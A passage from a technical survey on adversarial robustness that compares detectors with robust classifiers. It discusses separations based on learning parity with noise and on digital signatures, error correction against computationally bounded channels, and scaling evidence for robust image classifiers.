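If the guesses were right for 90 per cent of strings, one could find bit j of s by comparing the guesses for r and for r with bit j flipped, then taking a majority vote over many r. This would work because flipping bit j of r changes ⟨r, s⟩ exactly when bit j of s is 1. At 55 per cent, one of the two guesses is wrong too often for the vote to work. Goldreich and Levin therefore pick a few random strings and try every possible combination of values for their parities with s. When the combination is right, the parities of all sums of these strings are also known, which gives many more strings with known parities. Each comparison can then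 use a known parity and only one guess from the classifier.

For k = 1,000, starting with 18 strings is enough to succeed more than half the time. There are 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, combinations to try. Each gives a candidate for s, which one can test by counting the places where Gs differs from z. The number of strings needed grows logarithmically with k, so the procedure takes polynomial time.

If LPN is hard at a noise rate of 8 per cent, no efficient learner can reliably produce classifiers that label 60 per cent of attacked inputs correctly, or any other fixed percentage above 50. A learned classifier's robust risk at 428 flips is therefore close to 50 per cent or worse, while the learned detector's robust risk with detection at 857 flips is zero. This is a separation in the learnability sense. It also rules out every efficient general conversion from detectors to classifiers, including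 one that reads the detector's code or retrains the model, because adding such a conversion to the detector's learner would give an efficient learner for the classifier.

The proof by Degwekar and colleagues for their own task suggests a shorter argument. It starts from the decision form of LPN, the assumption that no fast algorithm can tell noisy codewords from uniformly random strings. All the columns of G except the first, together with the noise, produce a word that looks random, and the first bit of s determines whether the first column is added to it. Adding a fixed string to a random string leaves it random, so words with either label look the same.

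### Dependence on the rejection rule

The detector rejects a codeword after a single flipped bit. Chen and colleagues' measure counts a rejection as an error if the input is within distance αε of the original. For any fixed α above zero, the detector would have to label words with a constant fraction of their bits wrong, which is again the LPN problem. The separation therefore holds at α = 0 and disappears for every fixed positive α as the codes grow. At n = 4,000 the change is gradual. With α = 0.05 the detector must correct about 40 flips, which Prange's method can do, but with α = 0.1 it must correct 85, which takes about 2³⁶ guesses.

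### Evidence that decoding is hard

Finding the nearest codeword is NP-hard, and *PCP-free APX-Hardness of Nearest Codeword and Minimum Distance* (2025) proves that approximating it within any constant factor is also NP-hard. These results do not give a separation, because they allow the received word to lie more than half the code's minimum distance from every codeword. For Reed–Solomon codes, for example, finding the most likely codeword for an arbitrary word is NP-hard, according to *Maximum-likelihood decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes is NP-hard*. But Bogdanov and colleagues note that efficient decoders for these codes work up to half the minimum distance, so a task built from a Reed–Solomon code would have both a fast detector and a fast robust classifier.

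The case for the separation therefore depends on LPN, a problem about random codes and random noise, being hard. *The Learning Stabilizers with Noise problem* (2024) reports that after more than 25 years of study, the fastest known algorithms, classical or quantum, still take exponential time. Statistical-query algorithms, which learn only from averages over the data, provably need exponential time. But *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) notes that this class excludes the best known LPN algorithms, so the proof is weaker evidence than it looks. The same paper lists three versions of the LPN assumption, which differ in how much time they assume a solver needs. The weakest assumes only that this time grows slightly faster than any polynomial, and even that is enough for the separation.

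For some cryptographic problems, a method that solves random instances would also solve the hardest ones. LPN has only a weak guarantee of this kind. According to *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026), the only known reduction, by Zvika Brakerski and colleagues, shows that LPN is hard at noise rates very close to 1/2 if a restricted decoding problem is hard in the worst case. That is too much noise for a separation, which allows a noise rate of at most about a quarter, because the attacker must flip fewer than d/2 bits and d is at most about half the length of a large binary code.

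### The nearest published task

Degwekar and colleagues sort classification tasks into five "worlds". Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proposed these in two earlier papers, the second with Yin Tat Lee. In World 1, no robust classifier exists. In World 2, robust classifiers exist but are all slow. In World 3, a fast one exists, but learning it takes too many examples. In World 4, a fast one can be learned from a feasible number of examples, but training takes too long. In World 5, fast training and fast classification are both possible, though perhaps nobody has found the algorithm. In World 1, Tramèr's theorem rules out a detector at twice the radius. A computational separation has to come from World 2 or World 4.

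Their task also uses a random linear code, of length 8k. One class is the codewords, and the other is the codewords with every bit flipped. This is the task above with a different code length and with the first column of G replaced by ones. The attacker flips a random 10 per cent of the bits, or 0.8k. Degwekar and colleagues do not discuss detectors, but they label natural inputs by Gaussian elimination, which can also check whether an input is natural. The two classes are about 2.36k flips apart, so a detector works at any smaller radius. The attacker's 0.8k flips are less than half that distance.

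The formal theorem for World 2 uses a stronger attack, with almost 2k flips. At that radius, an unbounded attacker can move any input halfway to the other class, so every classifier fails however much computation it uses. The 10 per cent attack in the overview avoids this problem.

Degwekar and colleagues give a second version of the separation, based on learning with errors (LWE), where the arithmetic is modulo a large number q instead of modulo 2. One class consists of the points of a lattice, and the other of the same points with q/2 added to every coordinate. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to q/10. A count like the one for binary codes shows that the classes are almost always at least q/4 apart, so a detector that solves linear equations modulo q withstands changes of up to q/5. Oded Regev proved that a fast algorithm for LWE would give a fast quantum algorithm for the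 hardest instances of certain lattice problems, a stronger guarantee than any known for LPN.

Another version of their binary task is in World 4. Inputs have 8n bits, and the code has n secret parity checks, each covering an odd number of positions, at most about √n/3. An attacker may flip up to √n bits. Each flip affects few of the secret checks, so at most a third of them fail on an altered codeword. Because each check covers an odd number of positions, flipping every bit of a codeword violates all of them, and the attacker can repair at most a third. A classifier that has the secret checks can therefore label the input by counting failures. Under the LPN assumption at noise rates around 1/√n, no fast learner does better than chance. A detector needs only ordinary parity checks, which a learner can find from examples. At this radius, fast learners can therefore produce a detector but not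 a robust classifier, although a fast robust classifier exists.

### Classifiers written with full knowledge of the code

LPN alone does not rule out a fast robust classifier for the first task, because someone with unlimited time could study G and store useful information about it in a program of polynomial size. Ruling this out requires that decoding remain hard even after unlimited preprocessing of the code. Jehoshua Bruck and Moni Naor proved in 1990 that decoding with preprocessing is hard in the worst case, under standard assumptions about NP. Degwekar and colleagues assume the average-case version, which states that for a random code and a constant noise rate, no stored information of polynomial size lets a fast algorithm tell noisy codewords from random strings.

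Preprocessing does help at low noise rates. The algorithm of Bogdanov and colleagues stores a list of parity checks that each involve few positions. Given a noisy word, it tries flipping each bit in turn and marks the bit as an error if the flip reduces the number of failed checks. This takes polynomial time at noise rates up to about (log k)²/k, compared with (log k)/k for Prange's method. Both rates go to zero as k grows, and at a fixed noise rate such as 8 per cent the stored list would have to be exponentially long. The guarantee also requires about half the bits in every nonzero codeword to be ones. In the code with n = 4,000, the share of ones ranges from about 21 to 79 per cent.

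Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, for most codes, no decision rule that counts failures in a polynomial-size list of checks can handle noise rates that grow faster than (log k)²/k. They do not expect an unconditional proof that covers all fast algorithms, because complexity theory has no methods for one.

*Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) makes a related assumption about a single public code. The assumption implies that no small program, even one designed after studying the code, can decode every word within a given radius of it. But a small program might still decode most words, so the assumption is too weak to replace Degwekar and colleagues' assumption. The claim that no fast robust classifier exists is therefore less secure than the claim that no fast learner can find one.

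### Tasks on which detection fails too

Many tasks in which robust classification is hard are equally hard for detectors. Bubeck and colleagues build one such task from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that fast algorithms cannot tell from a truly random one. One class consists of the generator's outputs and the other of truly random strings. If inputs contain only these strings, no fast learner can label even natural inputs, so no detector is possible either. Bubeck and colleagues therefore add a coordinate that gives the label, which makes natural inputs easy to classify. An attacker can change that coordinate, and a learned classifier then does no better than chance.

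After an attacker flips the label bit, a learned detector cannot reliably tell that the bit no longer matches the string. A generator output with its bit flipped is a random-looking string with the label bit for random strings, so it looks just like a natural input of the other class. A learned detector has to accept such natural inputs and label them by their class, so it also accepts the altered input and returns the wrong label. The same attack works in the other direction. A learned detector with a risk of 5 per cent on natural inputs therefore fails on about 95 per cent of them after one flip.

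Anyone who knows the generator's trapdoor, two secret prime factors of a large number, can recognise its outputs. This is enough to detect a flipped label bit, but if the attacker also flips some bits of the string, the detector must tell noisy generator outputs from random strings, which is what a robust classifier must do. Degwekar and colleagues note that the trapdoor is known to help only when the number of flips is constant, because a program can then try every possible set of flipped positions. Whether it helps with more flips appears to depend on open questions in computational number theory.

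The task that Degwekar and colleagues build from average-case hard functions fails in the same way. Let g be a function whose one-bit output no fast program can predict noticeably better than by guessing. A class 0 input is the bit 0 followed by an encoding of (x, g(x)), and a class 1 input is the bit 1 followed by an encoding of (x, 1 − g(x)). The encoding uses an error-correcting code with a fast decoder, so a classifier with unlimited time can undo the attacker's changes and compute g. If the attacker flips the first bit of a class 0 input, a detector can tell the result from a natural class 1 input only by computing g(x). Every fast detector that does well on natural inputs therefore fails after one flip, even if it was written with full knowledge of the task.

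Repeating the label bit does not fix this construction. With 101 copies, an attacker must flip all 101 to make them indicate the other class, so a detector that rejects any disagreement withstands 100 flips. A classifier that takes a majority vote of the copies withstands 50. The detector therefore withstands twice as many flips as the classifier, which is exactly the factor of two in Tramèr's theorem, and both programs are fast.

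In the linear-code task, by contrast, the label is spread over the whole codeword. Small changes hide the label from fast classifiers, but the altered word fails the parity checks. An attacker must flip at least 858 bits to reach a word that passes the checks and has a different label. Garg and colleagues instead use digital signatures to stop attackers from making altered inputs look natural.

### From hard tasks to cryptography

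Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse, which they call a "win-win" result. Either one can quickly learn an efficient robust classifier, or the task gives rise to new cryptography. If some robust classifier is right on at least 90 per cent of inputs under attack, but a single fast attacker holds every efficiently learned classifier to at most 60 per cent accuracy, then one-way functions exist.

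The proof compares the distribution of altered inputs that the attacker produces from class 0 with the distribution it produces from class 1. The robust classifier can distinguish the two, so they are statistically far apart. No efficient learner can distinguish them, so they are computationally close. A known theorem gives a one-way function from any two such distributions, provided that a fast program can sample from both.

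The task resembles public-key encryption if a learner can generate fresh inputs of either class. Anyone can then encrypt a bit by drawing an input from the corresponding class and applying the attack, and the owner of the robust classifier decrypts the bit by labelling the result. The scheme also requires a way to create the task together with its robust classifier, which may not exist for tasks that come from nature. The task with secret parity checks satisfies both conditions, and its proof of hardness is the security proof of a public-key scheme that Michael Alekhnovich published in 2003.

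The converse also applies to separations between detection and classification. If a detector has low robust risk with detection against unbounded attackers at ε, Tramèr's theorem gives a robust classifier at ε/2. The converse's proof does not require this classifier to be fast. So if one fast attacker defeats every learned classifier at ε/2 and a fast program can generate the natural inputs, the separation implies that one-way functions exist, which is a stronger consequence than P ≠ NP.

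Degwekar and colleagues write that they would be very surprised if public-key cryptography, or even one-way functions, arose from natural tasks such as image classification. Their optimistic interpretation is that where a natural task has a robust classifier, a fast algorithm can probably find it, even if nobody has discovered that algorithm yet. If they are right, natural tasks are unlikely to separate detection from classification the way random codes do.

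This is a judgement about which tasks are likely to arise naturally, and the theorem only partly supports it. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so deriving them from photographs would be surprising but not contradictory. Degwekar and colleagues also point out that their theorem needs a single attacker that succeeds against every learned classifier, whereas attacks on image classifiers usually search for a change that fools a particular model. They do not know how to build a one-way function if each learned classifier only has its own fast attacker. A natural task could therefore be hard to learn robustly in this weaker sense without yielding any cryptography.

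## The case for a separation from digital signatures

The detector for the linear-code task withstands attackers with unlimited computing power, but it exists only because the task comes from a code. Garg and colleagues build a detector that withstands only polynomial-time attackers, but they can build it on top of almost any classification task, including those on which every fast detector fails after a single flip.

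### How signatures work

A digital signature lets a reader check that nobody has changed a message since its author signed it. A signature scheme consists of three fast algorithms. The first generates a secret signing key and a public verification key. The second uses the signing key to compute a short string, the signature, from a message. The third uses the verification key to accept or reject a signature on a message, and it must accept every genuine signature. The scheme is secure if a polynomial-time attacker who knows the verification key and has seen one signed message has only a negligible chance of producing an accepted signature on a different message.

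In Leslie Lamport's 1979 signature scheme for a one-bit message, the signer picks two random strings, r₀ and r₁, and publishes f(r₀) and f(r₁), where f is a one-way function. The signer reveals r₀ to sign 0 and r₁ to sign 1. Anyone can verify the signature by applying f to the revealed string and comparing the result with the published value. To forge a signature on 1, someone who has seen r₀ must find a string that f maps to f(r₁), which is hard by assumption. An attacker with unlimited time can find one by trying every string. The same kind of search defeats any signature scheme with a public verification key, so these schemes protect only against computationally bounded attackers.

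### A task with signed inputs

Garg and colleagues start with any task and any classifier h for it, with risk α on natural inputs. Their Construction 7 produces the natural inputs of a new task as follows:

1. Draw an input x and its label y from the original task.
2. Generate a new pair of keys and sign x. Call the signature σ and its length ℓ.
3. Encode the verification key as a string of n bits, using an error-correcting code from which a fast decoder can recover the key after any cn flips, where c is a fixed fraction.
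4. Join x, σ and the encoded key into one input with the label y.

The model for the new task decodes the key and uses it to check whether σ is a valid signature for x. If it is, the model returns h(x); otherwise it rejects.

A single pair of keys for the whole task would be simpler, but a learner would then need the verification key in addition to its examples, and nobody without the signing key could generate natural inputs. Attaching a new key to each input solves both problems, but it also lets anyone generate a pair of keys, sign an altered input and attach the new verification key. The error-correcting code blocks this attack because the attacker has to flip more than cn bits to make the decoder return a different key.

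By Theorem 8, the model's risk is at most α, plus a negligible amount, against every polynomial-time attacker who may flip up to cn bits. The proof uses the fact that the decoder still recovers the original key after so few flips. If the attacker leaves x unchanged, the model either rejects or returns h(x), which is wrong for a share α of inputs. If the attacker changes x, the model accepts only if the attacker has forged a signature. When the encoded key makes up a fixed share of the input, cn is a constant fraction of all the bits.

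An unbounded attacker needs far fewer flips. If b flips in x are enough to fool h, the attacker makes them, searches for a valid signature on the changed input and writes it over the old one. This takes at most b + ℓ flips, so the model's risk at b + ℓ is at least as high as the robust risk of h at b. Garg and colleagues use signatures whose length ℓ grows only as a power of log n. Signatures this short require one-way functions that take exponential time to invert.

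A CIFAR-10 image has 24,576 bits and can be signed with Ed25519, a widely used scheme with 256-bit verification keys and 512-bit signatures. A standard error-correcting code can encode the key in about 25,000 bits so that a decoder recovers it after any 5,000 flips. Forging an Ed25519 signature on an ordinary computer takes around 2¹²⁸ steps with the best known method, so no realistic attacker with 5,000 flips can make the model accept an altered image. An attacker with unlimited time needs at most 512 more flips than it takes to fool the original classifier.

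### From signed inputs to a separation

Theorem 8 compares two kinds of attacker on one model, but the question about detection also requires a limit on what classifiers can do. Corollary 9 partly supplies this limit by applying the construction to a task that no fast learner can learn robustly. The signed model still has risk α, plus a negligible amount, against bounded attackers with cn flips, while every fast learner's model fails against unbounded attackers with b + ℓ flips. The corollary gives this failure rate as nearly 100 per cent. That cannot be right for two equally common classes, because a program that always answers "cat" is right half of the time under any attack. The hardness proofs behind the corollary support a figure of about 50 per cent.

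Corollary 9 gives the attacker unlimited time, but a simple attack is enough to separate detectors from classifiers. The following argument follows from the results of Garg and colleagues, though they do not make it. It uses the task that Degwekar and colleagues build from a hard-to-predict function g. The first bit of a natural input gives its class, and the rest encodes (z, g(z)) in class 0 or (z, 1 − g(z)) in class 1.

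Suppose every input is signed as in Construction 7. The attacker sets the first bit to 0 and replaces the signature with zeros, which takes at most 1 + ℓ flips and almost no computation. The detector rejects the altered input, except in the negligible share of cases where the zeros happen to form a valid signature. The detector labels natural inputs by their first bit, so α = 0, and by Theorem 8 its risk stays negligible against every polynomial-time attacker with up to cn flips.

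A classifier has to label the altered input, which now consists of the encoding with its first bit set to 0, a string of zeros, and a key unrelated to the label. A fast classifier that did this noticeably better than chance could also be used on the unsigned task. Given an unsigned input whose first bit the attacker has set to 0, one would generate a key, attach it and a string of zeros, and run the classifier. This would label the altered unsigned inputs noticeably better than chance, which Degwekar and colleagues show is essentially as hard as computing g. Every fast classifier is therefore right about half the time, even one written with full knowledge of the task.

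The attacker has to erase the signature as well as the first bit, because a classifier with the original signature could try both values of the bit and keep the one for which the signature is valid.

For large n, 1 + ℓ is far smaller than cn/2, so fast classifiers fail well within half of the detector's radius. The separation also holds under the learnability reading, because the decoding and verification procedures are public and the detector's learner only has to learn that the first bit gives the label.

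Under that reading, it is enough to assume that one-way functions exist. Degwekar and colleagues use only one-way functions to build a version of the task in which g depends on a secret key that examples do not reveal. John Rompel proved in 1990 that one-way functions are also enough to build signatures. These signatures may be longer than the ones in Construction 7, but a length of about √n would be short enough, since it is much less than cn/2.

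This assumption is weaker than the hardness of learning parity with noise, and the gap between the two radii is much larger than in the linear-code task. However, the detector is safe only against computationally bounded attackers. Degwekar and colleagues defend that standard in defining when robust classification is hard. Their definition requires an efficient attack because, they argue, adversarial examples that nobody can find are not a problem.

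Like the separation from codes, the separation from signatures disappears under Chen and colleagues' measure for any fixed α above zero. For large n, the attack above is small enough that rejecting it counts as an error under that measure, so the detector would have to label an input that no fast program can label.

### Why an exhaustive search does not help

Tramèr's conversion gives a robust classifier that is too slow to use in the linear-code task, but in the signed task it fails even with unlimited time. If an attacker takes a class 1 input, sets its first bit to 0 and erases the signature, the detector rejects the result, so the conversion searches for an accepted input nearby. One is the original, which has the label 1. Another keeps the altered first bit and carries a valid signature on the altered version, and the detector labels it 0. No bounded attacker could have computed that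 signature, but an exhaustive search will find it.

Choosing the closest accepted input does not solve the problem. The string of zeros is about as far from a valid signature on the altered version as from the signature on the original, so the choice is close to a coin toss. A polynomial-time search would almost never find any accepted input, because it would have to forge a signature.

Tramèr's Theorem 4 still holds because its risks are defined against computationally unbounded attackers. Against them, the signed detector's robust risk with detection is 100 per cent at 1 + ℓ flips, so the theorem gives no useful bound on the classifier.

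A slow robust classifier exists for this task, because a program with unlimited time can decode the altered input and compute g. Signing a much simpler task rules out even a slow robust classifier. Let the original input be a single random bit that is also its own label. A signed input then consists of the bit, its signature and the encoded key. The attacker again sets the bit to 0 and erases the signature, which leaves no information about the label. Every classifier is therefore wrong on half of all inputs, however much computation it uses. The detector still has negligible risk against every bounded attacker with up to cn flips.

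This example shows that, against bounded attackers, a detector that works at radius ε does not guarantee that any classifier works at ε/2. The equivalence between detection and classification can therefore fail even when the conversion is allowed unlimited time. The example is not a computational separation, because no amount of time would help the classifier.

The same point limits Tramèr's use of his theorem to judge published detectors. He treats their reported results against particular attacks as an approximation of their worst-case performance. This approximation would be badly wrong for a signed detector, because every feasible attack fails even though successful alterations exist for every input. However, he notes that many published detectors apply a simple statistical test to a network's internal features. Nothing suggests that fooling such a test is as hard as forging a signature,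 so his inference is still reasonable for these detectors.

### Robustness without rejection

Some systems cannot reject an input. Garg and colleagues give the example of a program that reads traffic signs and has to decide in real time. In Construction 13, they therefore build a second task on which a classifier that always answers is robust against bounded attackers.

Each input in this task contains an encoded message, n copies of a short string and an encoded verification key. The string is a valid signature on the message in class 1, and a random string that is not a valid signature in class 0. The classifier decodes the message and the key, and returns 1 if any of the n copies is a valid signature. An attacker has to forge a signature to get a class 0 input classified as 1, and has to damage all n copies, which takes at least n bit flips, to get a class 1 input classified as 0.

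By Theorem 14, this classifier makes no errors on natural inputs and has negligible risk against bounded attackers who flip up to cn bits. An unbounded attacker can insert one forged signature into any class 0 input, which raises the risk to 50 per cent with only ℓ flips. The guarantee is weaker than Theorem 8's in that cn flips are a shrinking share of the input as n grows, because the n copies make the input more than nℓ bits long.

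A classifier that must always answer can therefore also benefit from limits on the attacker. Such limits do not help on the tasks from Construction 7, because each input has only one signature and the attacker can erase it. If the inputs of the single-bit task instead held n copies of the bit and its signature, a classifier could return the bit from any copy with a valid signature, and an attacker would have to damage every copy.

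### Correcting errors from a bounded attacker

Coding theorists had already found a more efficient way to combine signatures with redundancy. In 1994, Richard Lipton proposed studying channels where an adversary corrupts messages but has only polynomial time to choose the errors. *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise* (Micali, Peikert and colleagues, 2005) showed how a receiver can correct far more errors on such a channel than on one where the adversary has unlimited computing power.

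When an unbounded attacker chooses which bits to flip, a receiver can recover the message only if fewer than a quarter of the bits are flipped, unless the transmitted strings are exponentially longer than the messages. With more errors, two different messages may fit the received string equally well. A list decoder instead returns a short list of candidates that includes the original message. Some codes have fast list decoders that work at any error rate below one half.

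Micali and colleagues use signatures to pick the right candidate. The sender signs the message, then encodes the message and signature together. The receiver, who knows the sender's verification key in advance, runs the list decoder and discards every candidate without a valid signature. A bounded attacker cannot forge a signature on a new message, but might make an old signed message appear in the list. The sender therefore includes a counter in each message before signing it, and the receiver keeps the valid candidate with the highest count.

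If one-way functions exist, this method corrects any fraction of errors below one half. No method can work at one half, because the received bits may then carry no information about the message. With larger alphabets, the receiver can correct more errors. If the transmitted string is 25 times as long as the message, the method can correct errors in almost 80 per cent of the symbols, compared with 48 per cent for the usual Reed–Solomon decoders.

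A conventional binary code can detect errors in almost half of the bits but correct them in only a quarter, which is the factor of two in Tramèr's theorem. When attackers are computationally bounded, this factor can be smaller or larger. If messages are signed and encoded, a receiver can correct errors almost up to the rate at which a conventional code can only detect them, so the factor of two can disappear. On the tasks from Construction 7, detectors withstand far more than twice as many flips as fast classifiers.

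Micali and colleagues also prove that their assumptions are necessary in this setting. If the channel has unlimited computing power and can flip more than a quarter of the bits, it can make a receiver without secrets or memory decode some message wrongly at least half the time. A channel with bounded computing power can also cause errors at these rates if the sender has no secret key, or if neither the sender nor the receiver keeps a record of past messages.

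Grossman, Holmgren and Yogev, in *Transparent Error Correcting in a Computationally Bounded World*, remove the secret key and the counter, so the sender and receiver share only a public random string. The method does not work above the quarter limit for binary codes, but it allows shorter encodings at some lower error rates. Its security requires an unusually strong hash function, and their only proof that one exists is in an idealised model where everyone has access to a truly random function.

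Grossman and colleagues also define the pseudodistance of a code, which is large if no fast program can find two messages with nearby codewords, even if such messages exist. A large minimum distance guarantees that an exhaustive search can correct errors, but a large pseudodistance does not. They describe a program that maps n-bit messages to n-bit strings by a well-hidden random permutation. Its pseudodistance is about n/2, but every string is a codeword, so no receiver can correct even one error. Nearest-point decoding fails on signed inputs for a similar reason, since an exhaustive search can find nearby points that a bounded attacker cannot.

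### When an attacker's limits can matter

Theorem 18 of Garg and colleagues shows that any gap between bounded and unbounded attackers requires hard problems in NP. Suppose a fast program can generate a task's inputs, and a fast learner produces models with a risk of at most 5 per cent against bounded attackers and at least 30 per cent against unbounded ones. One can then generate hard logical formulas by training a model, drawing a natural input and writing a formula whose solutions are the successful attacks on that input. If the model includes a detector, the formula must also require that the model accepts the altered input. At least 30 per cent of these formulas have a solution, but a fast program can find one for at most about 5 per cent of them.

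The proof widens this gap by combining many such formulas into a single problem. Solving that problem means solving more than a set share of the formulas, here 17.5 per cent, which is halfway between the two rates. Combining many of these larger problems gives formulas that almost always have a solution but that fast programs almost never solve. NP problems must therefore be hard on average as well as in the worst case.

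So if NP problems were easy on average, every efficiently learned detector that withstood bounded attackers on such a task would withstand unbounded ones almost as well. By Tramèr's theorem, a robust classifier would then exist at half the radius. Garg and colleagues leave open whether a gap between the two kinds of attacker also implies that one-way functions exist. Their proof does not show this, because the program that generates a formula does not also produce its solution.

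Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attack on inputs with independent coordinates shows that computational hardness is not enough to protect a model on every task. Their attacker goes through the coordinates in order and uses random completions of the input to estimate the probability that the model will err. If some value of the current coordinate would raise this probability by about 1/√n or more, the attacker uses that value. Otherwise, it changes the coordinate only if the present value lowers the probability.

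To raise the error rate from μ to ρ, this attack changes at most (2/μ)·√(n·ln(2/(1 − ρ))) coordinates on average. For an input with a million coordinates, raising the error rate from 5 to 99 per cent takes at most about 92,000 changes. The bound is less useful for small inputs or very accurate models. If the initial error rate in this example were 0.4 per cent, the bound would exceed the million coordinates available.

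The proof works for any yes-or-no property of the input, including "the model accepts this input and labels it wrongly", so it also applies to detectors. A label is wrong here if it differs from the correct label of the altered input, which may not be the original label. The attack then defeats any detector that accepts and mislabels a constant share of natural inputs. A detector has little evidence to use on such tasks, because values that can occur separately in natural inputs can also occur together in one.

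This result does not apply to signed inputs, because the signature depends on the rest of the input. It does not apply to photographs either, because their pixels also depend on one another. But ordinary photographs have no known feature that is easy to check and infeasible to forge. Garg and colleagues list as an open problem whether an attacker's limited computing power can protect a model at all in a natural task such as image classification.

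## Whether extra computation makes classifiers more robust

For photographs, which contain no parity checks or signatures, the answer depends on how much robustness a classifier would gain from unlimited computation at inference. If the gain would be small, Tramèr is right that a strong detector is as surprising as a fast robust classifier at half the radius. A large gain would mean that a strong detector could exist even if every fast classifier is weak. Tramèr expects a small gain, mainly because image classifiers seem to be limited by data before they are limited by computation.

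### A task on which only data helps

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study a task with two classes whose averages are θ and −θ, where θ is an unknown list of d numbers with Euclidean length √d. A natural input is its class average plus independent Gaussian noise in every coordinate. The noise's standard deviation can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4), far more than the typical size of θ's entries. Even so, one labelled example is enough to classify natural inputs with 99 per cent accuracy. The learner uses the example as its estimate of θ (with the sign reversed if it comes from the other class) and classifies a new input by the sign of its dot product with that estimate.

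Suppose there are a million coordinates, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. An estimate of θ from one example is mostly noise, but over a million coordinates the noise nearly cancels and the signal adds up. For an input from the positive class, the total is about 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of about 100,000, so mistakes almost never happen. The entries of the estimate have an average size of about 8, so an attacker who knows the estimate can push each coordinate against it by 0.2, which lowers the total by 1.6 million and flips nearly every label. If the learner averages 100 examples instead, the average size falls to about 1.2, and the classifier withstands pushes of 0.8.

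Averaging on the order of ε²√d examples gives a classifier with at most 1 per cent robust risk at a small constant radius ε in the ℓ∞ norm. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every learning algorithm, whatever model or amount of computation it uses, has an expected robust risk of almost 50 per cent or more, because the examples do not contain enough information about θ. Since the averaging classifier is fast, extra computation can make a real difference only in the narrow range between the two bounds.

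On another of their tasks, a small computation at inference removes the need for extra data. Each input is a string of d entries, each 1 or −1. The two classes have opposite typical strings, and a natural input differs from its class's typical string in slightly fewer than half of its entries. One example is again enough to classify natural inputs. A learner that uses only linear classifiers needs many more to withstand attacks, up to about √d/log d at the largest attack radius the proof covers. But a classifier can first round each entry to 1 or −1, whichever is closer. This undoes any change of less than 1 to an entry, so one example is enough to withstand these attacks too.

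This rounding is an easy case of nearest-point decoding, since it returns the closest string that could be a natural input. The matching detector rejects any input with an entry other than 1 or −1, and it works against every change smaller than 2. In the linear-code task, nobody knows a fast way to find the closest natural input. Schmidt and colleagues' results therefore show that a lack of data can be the only obstacle, depending on the task. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that MNIST resembles the rounding task because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Adding a rounding layer to an ordinary network gave almost the best robustness known at the time against changes of 0.1 per pixel.

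### What larger models and more images have achieved

CIFAR-10 images have no such simple structure, and the evidence there comes from adversarial training, which alters each training image with an attack and then trains the model on it with its correct label. Schmidt and colleagues trained a standard network this way until it labelled essentially all the training images correctly under attack. On new images, it was right about 87 per cent of the time without an attack and 47 per cent under attack, then the best published result. Tramèr takes this training result as a sign that computation was not the limit.

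This is good evidence about training but weak evidence about inference. A program that stores all 50,000 training images and returns the label of the closest one would also make no mistakes on them under attacks of 8 colour steps, if images with different labels are always more than 16 steps apart. Its perfect score would not show how much a longer computation could improve the labels of new images.

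The additional data need not be labelled. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust risk into the model's errors on natural inputs and the instability of its predictions under attack. Measuring instability requires no labels, so a learner can reduce it using unlabelled images, which they found improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove for tasks like those of Schmidt and colleagues that additional data can at first widen the gap in natural accuracy between robustly trained and ordinary models.

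Later work also made data and computation harder to separate, because researchers now generate most of their training images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) trained its best CIFAR-10 model on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The model correctly classified 74 per cent of test images against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at 8 colour steps, which was 3 percentage points above the previous record. If an image generator has learned only from the original 50,000 photographs, any robustness its images add to a classifier comes from computation.

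To predict the effect of further growth, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. For images of perfect quality, their formula for the model's loss, a measure of error that includes errors under attack, is

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. Larger networks reduce the A term and more images reduce the B term, but neither reduces E. With good synthetic images, the best use of ten times as much training computation is a network about 3.6 times as large and about 2.7 times as many images. Neither size nor data is the sole limit in this range. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90 per cent, although this is an extrapolation far beyond the models they trained.

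They also found that the previous record holder was larger than it needed to be. A model with a better balance of network size and data beat it with 20 per cent less computation in training and 70 per cent less at inference. This supports Tramèr, since robustness rose while the computation needed to run the model fell.

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, a 2023 paper, also reports that larger models do not become proportionately more robust. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the best model cited in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) has about a billion parameters and was trained on about 5 billion examples. It correctly classifies 83.9 per cent of unaltered images and 71 per cent of those attacked at 4 colour steps. In October 2025, *Get RICH or Die Scaling*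 (McDonald, Lei and colleagues) still described robustness on CIFAR-10 as an unsolved problem.

All these models answer quickly, so their results show how much robustness training can buy, not how much a search at inference could add.

### Searching for a natural image

Several image defences search at inference, but only for a limited number of steps. Purification gradually changes the input image to improve a score, which often comes from a second network trained on natural images, then passes the result to an ordinary classifier. This is a rough version of nearest-point decoding, with the score replacing the detector and the gradual changes replacing the exhaustive search. Other defences adjust the classifier's internal values for each image.

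Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine such defences on CIFAR-10. They chose attacks to suit each defence and assumed that the attacker knew the classifier, any second network and the search procedure. All nine defences were less robust than their inventors had reported. Seven of them use purification, and for these the table gives robust accuracy at 8 colour steps, in per cent:

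| Running time (classifier alone = 1) | Reported by inventors | Found by Croce and colleagues | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| 40 | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| 46 | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| 176 | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| 407 | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| 518 | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |

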